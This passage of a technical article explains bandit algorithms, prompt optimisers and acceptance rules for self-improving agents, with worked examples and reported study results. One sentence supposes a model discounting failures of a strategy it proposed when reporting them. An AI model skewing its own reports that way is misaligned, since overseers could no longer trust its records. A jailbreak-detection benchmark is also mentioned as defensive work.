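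The evidence from each comparison is limited. Cloos and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores. With five runs on each side, its two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/252, or about 0.008, even if every run of one version scores higher than every run of the other. Three agents and four goals make 12 comparisons, so chance alone would produce 0.6 significant differences on average at the 5% level. The large effects are still convincing because they match the content of each deleted note. However, the researchers selected these three agents, so the results don't show how often notes typically help or harm.

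The travel agent could test its calendar lesson in the same way, by running one copy with the lesson and one without it on the same requests. The result would apply only with the rest of its current memory and harness unchanged. The agent would also have to delete every version of the lesson from the second copy. If two notes contain the advice to read the calendar first, removing either one may change nothing. An agent that tested them one at a time could conclude that both were useless, delete them, and start booking flights on days when its customers are busy. Switching lessons on and off at random, as Mitra and Saluja did, avoids this problem because some runs would lack both notes.

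## Choosing among many strategies with few trials

The travel agent needed about 460 paired requests to detect a five-point gain from a single new strategy. But a model that reads a batch of trajectories can easily propose 30 new strategies at once. Even if all 30 tests shared the incumbent's runs, they would take more than 14,000 runs, many of them on strategies that had looked poor from the start. An agent can avoid many of these runs by using early results to choose what to try next.

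Statisticians call this problem the multi-armed bandit, after an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and every pull costs money. For an agent, each strategy is an arm with an unknown success rate, and each trial uses computing time or risks a failed task. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats candidate prompts as arms. Running a prompt on a randomly chosen input is a pull, and the score of the model's answer is the payout.

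### Two different goals

Suppose the travel agent has four strategies that succeed 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% of the time (invented numbers, which the agent doesn't know). If it splits 100 customers equally among them, it can expect about 59 successful bookings. With the best strategy alone it would expect 70. The difference of about 11 bookings is the regret:

R = Σ (μ* − μₜ)

Here μ* is the success rate of the best strategy, μₜ is the success rate of the strategy used for customer t, and the sum is over all customers. When the customers are real, it is important to keep R low, so the agent should move away from poor strategies while it is still learning.

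Failed trials in a simulated booking system harm nobody, so the agent only needs to identify the best strategy by the time its budget runs out. This problem is called best-arm identification. If the agent picks the 60% strategy by mistake, its success rate on later bookings will be ten percentage points lower than it could have been, however well the trials went.

Shi and colleagues argue that choosing a prompt usually belongs to the second kind of problem. An algorithm designed for low regret soon stops using the runner-up, because each use is likely to add to regret, but the agent needs to keep trying the runner-up to find out whether it is really worse. Theorists also understood regret first. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, described the limit on regret as already well known when they studied how to identify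 the best arm.

### Losing little while learning

The simplest rule is to use whichever strategy has the best record so far. Suppose the incumbent is known to succeed 60% of the time, and a new candidate has a true success rate of 70%. The agent drops the candidate as soon as its measured success rate falls below 60%. There is a 30% chance that the candidate fails on its first run and is dropped immediately. There is a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance that it succeeds once and then fails, which lowers its measured rate to 50%. The agent therefore discards the better strategy within two runs in 51% of cases, and eventually in about 69%.

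Upper-confidence-bound selection, or UCB, prevents this by giving rarely tried strategies the benefit of the doubt. Before each run, the agent calculates a score for every strategy k and uses the one with the highest score:

scoreₖ = (measured success rate of k) + c√(ln t / Nₖ)

Nₖ is the number of times the agent has tried strategy k, t is the total number of runs, and c sets how much the agent explores. Suppose c is 1, and one strategy has succeeded in 28 of 40 runs and another in 6 of 10. The first scores 0.70 + 0.31 = 1.01 and the second 0.60 + 0.63 = 1.23, so the agent tries the second. Its bonus shrinks with each run, and if it keeps succeeding 60% of the time, the agent returns to the first after about 14 more runs.

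Thompson sampling uses random draws instead. The agent represents what it knows about each strategy's success rate p with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. It can start with a = b = 1, which makes all rates equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. After seven successes and three failures, the distribution is Beta(8, 4), with an average of 8/12 = 67%. Another success would raise the average to 9/13 = 69%, while a failure would lower it to 8/13 = 62%.

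Before each run, the agent draws a random success rate from each strategy's distribution and uses the strategy with the highest draw. Suppose a second strategy has two successes and two failures, so its distribution is Beta(3, 3). This distribution averages only 50%, but it is wide enough that its draw exceeds the one from Beta(8, 4) in 24% of cases. The agent therefore tries the second strategy in about a quarter of its next runs. The 24% is also the probability that the second strategy is better, given these results and the starting assumption. The agent tries it less as evidence against it builds up.

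### Finding the best strategy within a budget

*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) proposed a simple method for the second goal, called successive rejects. The agent tries all the strategies equally often, drops the worst, and repeats this with the rest until one is left. The paper also contains a version of UCB that explores more than usual, but unlike successive rejects, it has a setting whose right value depends on how hard the problem is, which the agent can't know beforehand.

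With K strategies and a budget of B trials, each surviving strategy should have this many trials by the end of phase j, rounded up:

nⱼ = (B − K) / [L × (K + 1 − j)], where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

For four strategies and 100 trials, L is 1.583 and 96/1.583 is 60.6. Dividing this by 4, 3 and 2 gives 15.2, 20.2 and 30.3, which round up to 16, 21 and 31.

| Phase | Strategies still in the test | Total trials of each by the end | New trials in this phase |
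|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 31 | 20 |

This uses 99 of the 100 trials. An equal split would give every strategy 25, so successive rejects takes trials from the two weakest and gives them to the finalists. If the finalists' true success rates are 70% and 60%, the worse one finishes ahead about 20% of the time with 31 trials each, compared with about 23% with 25 trials each. The improvement is small, and the agent may already have dropped the best strategy in the first phase.

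A budget of 100 is simply too low for these four strategies. Audibert and colleagues show that finding the best arm takes a number of trials of the order of

Σ 1/Δₖ²

where Δₖ is the gap between the best strategy and strategy k, and the sum leaves out the best one. For gaps of 10, 15 and 20 points, this is 100 + 44 + 25 = 169. The formula gives only the rough scale, but it shows that the closest rival uses up most of the budget. A strategy that is 20 points worse needs a quarter as many trials as one that is 10 points worse.

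### What no method can guarantee

Dropping strategies early doesn't always help. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, calculated how fast the risk of a wrong choice falls as the number of trials grows. For three strategies with success rates of 50%, 30% and 30%, successive rejects needs about 1% more trials than an equal split to reach the same very low risk. The two weaker strategies are equally hard to rule out, so dropping one early brings little benefit.

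With only two strategies, dropping one ends the comparison. Wang and colleagues prove that, with large samples and a fixed budget, any method that beats an equal split on some two-strategy problems with pass-or-fail results must do worse on others. An agent choosing between its current strategy and one candidate therefore has no general reason to prefer a bandit to an equal split, though it can still save trials by stopping early when one strategy is clearly ahead.

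Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025) show in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* that with three or more strategies, some elimination plans beat an equal split on every problem, again in large samples. In one of their examples, an agent with four strategies and 100 trials would divide 67 trials among all four and drop the worst. It would then divide the other 33 among the remaining three and use all the results to choose the best of those three. The proof assumes bell-shaped scores with equal variance, which pass-or-fail results match only roughly. The original version of successive rejects isn't one of the plans that always beat an equal split.

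Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, compares real methods with an imaginary tester that knows all the success rates in advance. The tester still has to run the trials, but it can choose the ideal share for each strategy before it begins. Goldberger proves that with three or more strategies, no method can match the tester on every problem, although researchers had hoped that an agent could do so by learning these shares along the way. With four strategies, every method has some problem on which it needs at least 1.31 times as many trials as the tester to reach the same low risk of error. With 30 strategies, the factor is more than 1.4.

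The difficulty is that the agent has to prepare for several possibilities. Suppose the third of four strategies looks poor after a few trials. The agent needs more trials of the third to learn whether those results were bad luck, and more trials of the first and second to learn which of those two is better. Dividing the trials ideally for one question leaves too few for the other, and the agent doesn't know which question matters. Goldberger's proof uses very large budgets and problems constructed to be awkward, so the factor of 1.31 doesn't predict how a travel agent with 100 trials would do. The proof does mean that two careful studies can rank the same methods differently because they used different tasks.

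### How prompt optimisers used bandits

Studies of prompt optimisation disagreed in this way. In ProTeGi, a system from Microsoft, a model reads the mistakes made with a prompt, criticises the prompt and rewrites it. The system keeps four prompts at a time and creates up to eight successors of each, so it repeatedly has to pick the best four of about 32. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of choosing, with an average of 25 or 50 evaluations per prompt. The model, an early GPT-3.5, had to recognise attempts to bypass an AI system's rules ("jailbreaks") and false political statements. Results are given as F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

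| Method of choosing | Jailbreaks, 25 | Jailbreaks, 50 | False statements, 25 | False statements, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Successive halving | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Successive halving drops the worse half of the prompts after each phase instead of only the worst one. Pryzant and colleagues had expected successive rejects to beat UCB, since they wanted the best prompts and didn't care about regret. They suggest that UCB may balance exploration better in practice, and they had set it to explore a lot. But the bandit methods differ by at most five points, from three repetitions with 150 test examples, so the differences could easily be noise. The bandit methods' lead over an equal split is more consistent.

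A year later, Shi and colleagues got the opposite ranking with their system TRIPLE. They gave each method 30 prompts and 150 evaluations, so an equal split could try each prompt only five times. Successive halving divided the budget into five phases of 30 evaluations. It dropped half the prompts after a single evaluation of each, but the last two received 15 evaluations each in the final phase alone. With GPT-3.5, it chose prompts that scored 15% higher on average than those from an equal split and 5% higher than those from UCB. (These are relative gains, so a 15% gain would take a score of 0.60 to 0.69.)

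The method can drop a prompt after one failed evaluation because it needs only one good prompt at the end. The best of the 30 has a good chance of failing once and being dropped, but several of the others are probably nearly as good, and one of them is likely to survive.

TRIPLE also includes continuous rejects, which Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023) developed from successive rejects in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*. This method can drop a prompt after any evaluation instead of waiting for the end of a phase. When Shi and colleagues replaced UCB with continuous rejects in ProTeGi, the final prompts scored higher on nine of 12 tasks, lower on two and the same on one.

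The advantage disappears when evaluations are plentiful. With ten evaluations per prompt, continuous rejects was 9.7% ahead of an equal split, but with 30 all the methods did about equally well. The gains were also measured on 12 of 47 tasks, chosen because the prompts' scores on them were neither close to zero nor close to perfect. On very easy or very hard tasks, the choice of prompt hardly matters. The tasks were all short, such as counting objects, so the results are weak evidence about long runs in which an agent takes dozens of steps.

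An agent with more candidates than trials can't try them all. Shi and colleagues also tested 150 prompts with a budget of 100 evaluations. One version of TRIPLE grouped similar prompts by their embeddings, then looked for the best group, and then for the best prompt within it. Another trained a small model to predict a prompt's score from its embedding. With GPT-3.5, the two versions did 21% and 28% better than Bayesian optimisation, an older method that also learns from similar candidates. This approach could also help an agent with many similar lessons, since the failure of one suggests that its near-copies may fail too.

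Some recent agents use ideas from bandit algorithms without running a separate competition between strategies. For example, TQG-Exp gives rarely tried lessons a bonus that works much like the one in UCB.

### Choosing between collections of past examples

The arms can also be examples instead of instructions. Shi and colleagues had TRIPLE choose four examples from a pool of 50 to put into a prompt. With only 100 evaluations for 230,300 possible sets, it had to estimate the value of each example from the sets in which it appeared. The better version of TRIPLE had an average rank of 1.33 among four methods on 12 tasks, compared with 2.83 for splitting the evaluations equally.

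In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian had an agent store every successful trajectory and retrieve similar ones as examples for later tasks. When they repeated this with the same tasks, some of the resulting collections worked noticeably better than others. An early success can influence many later ones, because the agent imitates it and then stores the imitations too.

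They therefore ran five agents side by side, each with its own collection. After 10 tasks, and each time the number of tasks doubled, they compared success rates since the previous checkpoint and replaced the worst collection with a copy of the best. The two copies then diverged as their agents solved more tasks. Selecting whole collections preserves combinations of examples that work well together, which an agent might miss if it judged each example separately.

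Sarukkai and colleagues also tried choosing single trajectories. They gave each trajectory τ a score

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ is the number of times the agent retrieved τ during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the agent retrieved a trajectory six times during a success and twice during a failure, its score is 6/8 = 0.75. For each training task, the final collection contained only the successful trajectory with the highest score.

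The table shows success rates for GPT-4o mini, now an old model, averaged over five repetitions. In ALFWorld the agent does simulated housework, in InterCode-SQL it queries databases, and in Wordcraft it combines elements to create new ones.

| Examples the agent could use | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few written by people | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| All its own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
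| The same, replacing the worst collection | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| The same, choosing the best trajectories | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Most of the gain came simply from storing successes. Replacing the worst collection improved the final score only on ALFWorld, and performance sometimes dipped early in training. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the dips to inaccurate estimates from few tasks. At a true success rate of 80%, ten tasks give a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the agents may well have discarded a good collection because of unlucky results.

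The score Q for single trajectories has a different weakness because it comes from observation. A trajectory that the agent happens to retrieve for easy tasks will look useful. Comparing only trajectories from the same training task reduces this problem, because the agent is likely to retrieve them in similar situations. Both kinds of selection required five times as many model calls during training but no extra calls afterwards.

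### When an A/B test is the better choice

A bandit is most useful when the agent has many strategies, the differences between them are large, and results arrive quickly. A bandit also helps when every failure affects a real customer. An A/B test is safer when the agent has only two strategies or needs to know how much better the winner is.

Bandits can mislead an agent when success rates change over time. Suppose two strategies both succeed 80% of the time in May but only 50% in June, when a strike disrupts flights. In May, the agent uses each for 50 customers. The first is slightly ahead by chance near the end of the month, so in June the agent uses it for 90 customers and the second for 10. On average, the first will have 40 + 45 = 85 successes in 140 runs, or 61%, and the second 40 + 5 = 45 in 60, or 75%. The second looks 14 points better, although the two are equally good.

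An A/B test with equal shares throughout would avoid this. An agent that has to use a bandit can compare the strategies within each month, or gradually give old results less weight. If it multiplies its old counts by 0.99 before adding each new result, the total count never exceeds about 100 runs. It also has to keep trying every strategy now and then, because one that failed in May may be the best in June.

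Even when nothing changes over time, the measured rates can be biased. Suppose the agent tries a strategy with a true success rate of 60% and drops it if the first run fails. If the first run succeeds, it makes one more. The measured rate is 0% with a probability of 40%, 50% with a probability of 24%, and 100% with a probability of 36%. The average is 0.12 + 0.36 = 48%, which is 12 points too low. Bad luck ends the trials and stays on the record, while good luck leads to more trials that correct it. (The winner's measured rate usually errs in the other direction, since the agent chose it for being high.)

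With Thompson sampling, the agent can correct for this bias by recording how likely it was to choose each strategy and giving unlikely choices more weight. Successive rejects provides no such probabilities because the results largely determine the choices. Imbens and colleagues also leave open how to calculate a p-value for the winner of their elimination plans. An agent can avoid both problems by using a bandit to narrow 30 candidates to one, then comparing that one with the incumbent in a paired test on new requests.

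The best strategy may depend on the request. In the earlier example, reading the calendar first helped flexible customers and harmed those with fixed dates. An ordinary bandit would settle on one order for everyone. A contextual bandit takes the kind of request into account, for example by keeping a separate Beta distribution for each strategy and kind of customer. Shi and colleagues suggest this approach for choosing prompts to suit each input, but they didn't test it. A contextual bandit needs more data, because four strategies and five kinds of customer make 20 combinations, and 100 trials allow only five for each.

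### Letting the model choose

An agent could also skip the algorithm and let the model read the record and decide what to try next. The model can use information that a bandit ignores, such as the reason for a failure. If a flight search failed because the site was down for an hour, the failure is weak evidence against the strategy. But the model may abandon a good strategy after one or two failures, and then never get the results that would correct the mistake.

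In Nakayashiki's experiment with the two export tools, a lesson about a single chance failure led some models to choose the worse tool despite a clear record of several hundred runs. The experiment didn't test exploration, because the log already showed which tool was better. Agents in the benchmark Learn2Play Bench had to explore for themselves, and some stopped exploring.

A developer can reduce the risk by dividing the work between the model and ordinary code. The model proposes strategies and reports failures the strategy didn't cause, such as a site being down. The code counts the other results and uses successive rejects or Thompson sampling to choose which strategy to try next. The model's reports still need checking, because it could discount too many failures of a strategy it proposed.

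## Adopting winners again and again

When the travel agent adopts a candidate, that candidate becomes the new incumbent, and the agent looks for a better one. If a model proposes four candidates in each of 20 rounds, the agent makes 80 comparisons, often on the same small selection set. Under the usual rule, greedy acceptance, a single worthless candidate had a 44% chance of replacing the incumbent in the earlier test with 20 requests. With four worthless candidates at once, the chance that at least one outscores the incumbent is about 74%.

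### A loop with greedy acceptance

Greedy acceptance can still produce large gains. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) uses it to improve a skill document that the agent reads before each task. The agent works through a batch of tasks, and a second model reads the trajectories and proposes changes to the document. By default, the system applies at most four edits at a time, so a single step can't erase most of the document. It then scores the new version on a selection set and keeps it only if the score rises.

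SkillOpt also keeps a list of rejected edits and how much each lowered the score, so that the model doesn't propose them again. Without this list, final scores on three benchmarks were 1.6 to 4.6 points lower.

Yang and colleagues took the final scores from a separate test set. SkillOpt had the best score or tied for it in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness that they tried. With GPT-5.5, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%, although the finished documents contained only one to four accepted edits.

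### The winner's curse

A candidate can lead a test because it is good or because it was lucky, and the one with the highest score is usually a bit of both. Its score therefore overstates its quality on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of this effect for an agent that compares several candidates with its incumbent. They write the measured gain of candidate k as

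Mₖ = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

Δₖ is the candidate's true gain over the incumbent, and these gains follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The error c comes from the incumbent's luck on these tasks. If the incumbent was unlucky, all the candidates look better by the same amount, so c can't change which of them wins. The error ηₖ comes from the candidate's own luck. Its variance is e² = v/n, where v is the candidate-specific noise variance per task and n is the number of tasks.

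Within one round, the measured gains therefore have a standard deviation of

σ = √(s² + e²)

The largest of four random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured gain is about 1.03σ above the mean of the four candidates. Only part of this lead is real. True differences between the candidates account for a share h = s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in their measured gains, and with bell curves the best estimate of a candidate's true lead is h times its measured lead. The rest is luck:

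overstatement = (1 − h) × 1.03σ

For example, the true gains of four candidates might have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, with v = 0.05. The table gives rounded results for two sizes of selection set.

| | 16 tasks | 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each candidate's score (e) | 5.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Spread of the measured gains (σ) | 6.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Share of the variance that is real (h) | 22% | 82% |
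| Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | 6.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Winner's true lead | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Overstatement | 5.1 points | 0.6 points |

With 16 tasks, most of the winner's lead is luck. The agent also chooses a better candidate with the larger set, where the winner's true lead is nearly twice as large. Testing more candidates on the small set helps less. Going from four candidates to 16 raises the factor from 1.03 to 1.77. The winner's true lead then rises by about one point, but the overstatement rises from 5.1 to 8.7 points.

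The formula describes the best-scoring candidate whether or not the agent adopts it. Greedy acceptance adopts it only if its measured gain is positive, which makes the bias worse when most candidates are harmful. If a candidate is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent and its measured gain has a standard error of 5 points, it has a 16% chance of looking better. When it does, the agent records an average gain of 2.6 points but actually loses 5.

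### How large the overstatement is in practice

Hu and Tang tested this with language models that rewrote their own instructions. Most runs used two small models from 2024, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (TREC), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solve school maths problems (GSM8K). These tasks require single answers rather than long agent runs, but the loop is the same. Each run started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions. The loop scored the new instructions on the same selection set in every round, while Hu and Tang measured the true effects on 600 held-out tasks.

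The first rewrite often helped on TREC, where a one-sentence instruction leaves much to improve. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. When candidates were compared on 16 selection tasks, the winner's true lead over the others was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. The bell-curve model predicted these ratios well on average, but its predictions were too high when a few rewrites were disastrous, because a bell curve makes such extremes very rare.

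Hu and Tang then fixed their hypotheses in a written plan and ran each loop eight times. The table gives the results for greedy acceptance in percentage points. The excess is the final selection score minus the held-out accuracy.

| Task and model | True gain, 16 tasks | True gain, 256 tasks | Excess, 16 tasks | Excess, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
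| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 tasks in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high. On Banking77, the loops' scores rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly. Larger selection sets reduced the overestimate everywhere, but they clearly produced better instructions only on TREC.

The problem persists with a newer model and a good starting point. Qwen3.5-4B began from a competent instruction it had written in an earlier run, so there was less left to gain. With 16 selection tasks, the apparent gains in its loops averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 tasks, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

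### Two prompt optimisers

The same overstatement appears in established prompt optimisers, which do more than replace one incumbent with another. *GEPA* (2025) explains that always revising the best prompt often leaves the search stuck, because once one prompt dominates, the optimiser uses up its budget on that prompt without learning new strategies. GEPA therefore records the highest score any prompt has reached on each task, and picks the next prompt to revise at random from the prompts that achieved one of these scores. A travel prompt that works badly overall could survive because it is the best for flights with a connection.

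MIPROv2, another optimiser, first writes a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them, using earlier scores to predict which are worth trying. Both optimisers return a version with the highest score on the selection set, so that score is still subject to the winner's curse. Hu and Tang ran each optimiser five times, and the table gives the average gains in points.

| Optimiser and task | Selection tasks | Gain on the selection set | Gain on held-out tasks |
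|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA with 16 tasks overstated its gain on TREC by 26.5 points, yet its prompts were about as good as those chosen with 256 tasks. Both versions had the same budget of 2,250 scored answers. With 16 tasks this was enough for a pool of 91 prompts, but with 256 for only nine, so the extra searching made up for the worse measurements. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases, and there the larger set doubled the true gain on TREC. It also cost 16 times as much to use. (None of this casts doubt on GEPA's published gains, which come from separate test sets.)

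### Lock-in

If an agent adopts a winner with a lucky score and reuses the same tasks, every later candidate has to beat that score. The lucky winner can then block candidates that are truly better, a result Hu and Tang call lock-in.

Suppose the travel agent's incumbent has a true success rate of 60%. With average luck, it scores 12 out of 20 on the selection set, and a new candidate with a true rate of 70% has a 77% chance of scoring higher. But if the incumbent won its place with a lucky 15 out of 20, and the harness keeps that score, the better candidate has only a 24% chance of beating that score.

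Lock-in also protects the agent from bad candidates. A candidate with a true rate of 55% has a 25% chance of beating a score of 12, but only a 2% chance of beating 15. Greedy acceptance on a reused selection set therefore becomes stricter over time, even though the rule stays the same.

In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 tasks, the incumbent's score was 7.6 points too high on average in the first three rounds and 13.6 points too high from the eleventh round on. In separate runs with greedy acceptance, 61% of the candidates outscored the incumbent in the first round, but only 1.7% did in rounds 11 to 20. It isn't clear how many good candidates the inflated scores excluded. In those late rounds, about 2% of the candidates were better than the incumbent by more than 1.8 points, the margin of error on the held-out tasks. Another 14% seemed better by less than that, which could be chance.

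One remedy is to draw new selection tasks for every round, which Hu and Tang tried on TREC with 64 tasks. Over three runs, the agent adopted 33 candidates, compared with 16 when tasks were reused, but its accuracy rose by only 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. This fits the idea that lock-in had been keeping bad candidates out. With fresh tasks, the incumbent loses its inflated score, and each harmful candidate gets a new chance to win by luck. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only three runs of each kind and the model produced fewer usable candidates in the runs with fresh tasks.

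### Correcting for a reused test set

The simplest correction for repeated testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 80 candidates and an overall limit of 5%, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.05/80, or about 0.0006. In McNemar's test, five wins without a loss are normally enough to adopt a candidate, but the correction raises this to 11, so the agent can hardly ever confirm an improvement on a small selection set. The agent must also know in advance how many candidates it will test.

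Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, because teams submit many entries and see each one's score on the same hidden test. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, announces a new best score only if it beats the old one by a set margin, so teams learn less from small differences due to chance. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, from the same year, gives out test-set scores only through a program that adds noise and limits the information in each answer. ZayxShawn argues that the standard remedies don't suit agents that improve on their own, because they rarely have a supply of new labelled tasks, and a larger selection set only postpones the problem.

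Another approach allows the reuse and corrects the final reported score. Hu and Tang's SIREN method estimates how much the score overstates performance after a search with a fixed budget, and gives a corrected estimate for the version the agent will deploy. It needs separate held-out tasks and assumptions about how the search chose its winner, and it doesn't prevent the agent from adopting bad versions along the way.

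### A betting test for every candidate

PACE is designed to prevent them by applying the betting test from the travel agent's earlier comparison to each new candidate. ZayxShawn compared it with greedy acceptance in agents that edited their own prompts. The agents ran on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and the selection set had 40 maths problems. ZayxShawn then tested the adopted edits on another 120 problems, used only for this check, and counted an adoption as a false commit if accuracy on them did not rise.

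In the first experiment, the prompt contained one very harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. Over five runs, greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. PACE adopted only the real improvement in each run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance gained 54 points on average and PACE gained 74, but the greedy runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

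An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did just as well as PACE here. The advantage of betting was that it let PACE stop early, so PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of about 18 points, PACE gained only 14, because it didn't always find enough evidence.

In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the model's answers varied randomly from run to run. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run and kept the original accuracy. These figures come from three runs per model. Some of the "false" changes may have helped a little, since 120 problems are too few to detect a gain of a point or two.

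PACE's 5% limit covers only one decision at a time, so an agent that tests 80 worthless candidates may still adopt up to four of them on average. The limit also assumes the agent chose the candidate independently of the test tasks. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent first picks the best of four candidates on the same tasks, or has already used those tasks in earlier rounds. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover a whole run, and relies on the experiments for that.

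### Giving broken tasks more weight

An edit can raise the average score and still break something that used to work. If the travel agent's new prompt fixes nine requests and breaks eight others, greedy acceptance adopts it. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats such losses as worse than missed gains, because an adopted edit becomes a permanent part of the skill document. It replaces the acceptance rule in SkillOpt's loop and keeps the rest.

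As in McNemar's test, SAGE counts the candidate's wins w and losses l. It adopts the candidate if three conditions hold:

- w − λl > 0, where λ is at least 1 and sets how many wins make up for one loss.
- The probability of at least w wins among the w + l discordant pairs is below α, if each pair has a λ/(1 + λ) chance of being a win.
- The losses are at most a share τ of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

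With λ = 1, the probability in the second condition is the p-value of McNemar's test. A candidate with nine wins and two losses then has p = 0.03 and passes at α = 0.05. With λ = 2, a candidate is worth adopting only if it wins more than two thirds of the discordant pairs in the long run. The same nine wins and two losses give p = 0.23, so SAGE keeps the incumbent. A candidate with no losses needs eight wins to pass, compared with five when λ = 1.

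Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on five benchmarks with four models, for a total of 20 settings. They measured the share of previously solved tasks that the adopted edits broke. This share was lower with SAGE than with greedy acceptance in 19 settings and equal in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, SAGE reduced it from 36.5% to 0% on the maths benchmark LiveMath, and from 42.8% to 0% on OfficeQA, which asks questions about historical US Treasury bulletins.

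SAGE also had the highest final score in all 20 settings and beat SkillOpt by an average of 8.7 points. A version without the significance test was 6.2 points ahead. Comparing the two documents on the same tasks can't by itself explain the 6.2-point lead, since w is greater than l exactly when the candidate has the higher average score. Any real benefit must come from giving losses more weight or limiting their number.

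### Do stricter rules produce better agents?

Hu and Tang reached a different conclusion. They compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules, again with eight runs per rule. One was McNemar's test at the 5% level. Another, select-then-confirm, picked the best candidate on half of the selection tasks and adopted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

The third rule used a pilot study to estimate how good the candidates usually are. In its simplest form, it adopts a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

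−μe²/s²

where μ is the average true gain of the candidates. If they lower accuracy by 2 points on average, and the other values are those of the worked example, the agent should require a measured gain of 6.9 points with 16 tasks but only 0.4 with 256. (This leaves out the incumbent's own error, which the full rule takes into account.)

The table gives the true gains in points with 16 selection tasks.

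| Task and model | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select-then-confirm | Pilot-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the rules beat greedy acceptance overall. Across the four settings, the pilot-based rule scored 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm scored 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The rule based on McNemar's test lost most of the gain on TREC.

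The stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions with fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28. PACE raised it by only 0.02, because the evidence was almost never strong enough to adopt anything. A rule can therefore improve individual decisions without producing a better agent after 20 rounds, perhaps because lock-in already makes greedy acceptance stricter in a complete run.

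### Why the studies disagree

The two studies tested different rules. Hu and Tang's closest equivalent to SAGE was McNemar's test, which doesn't give losses extra weight. They didn't include PACE in their pre-registered runs either, although they tried a different betting test in a few earlier runs. That test adopted nothing with 16 tasks, and with 64 it did no better on TREC than greedy acceptance.

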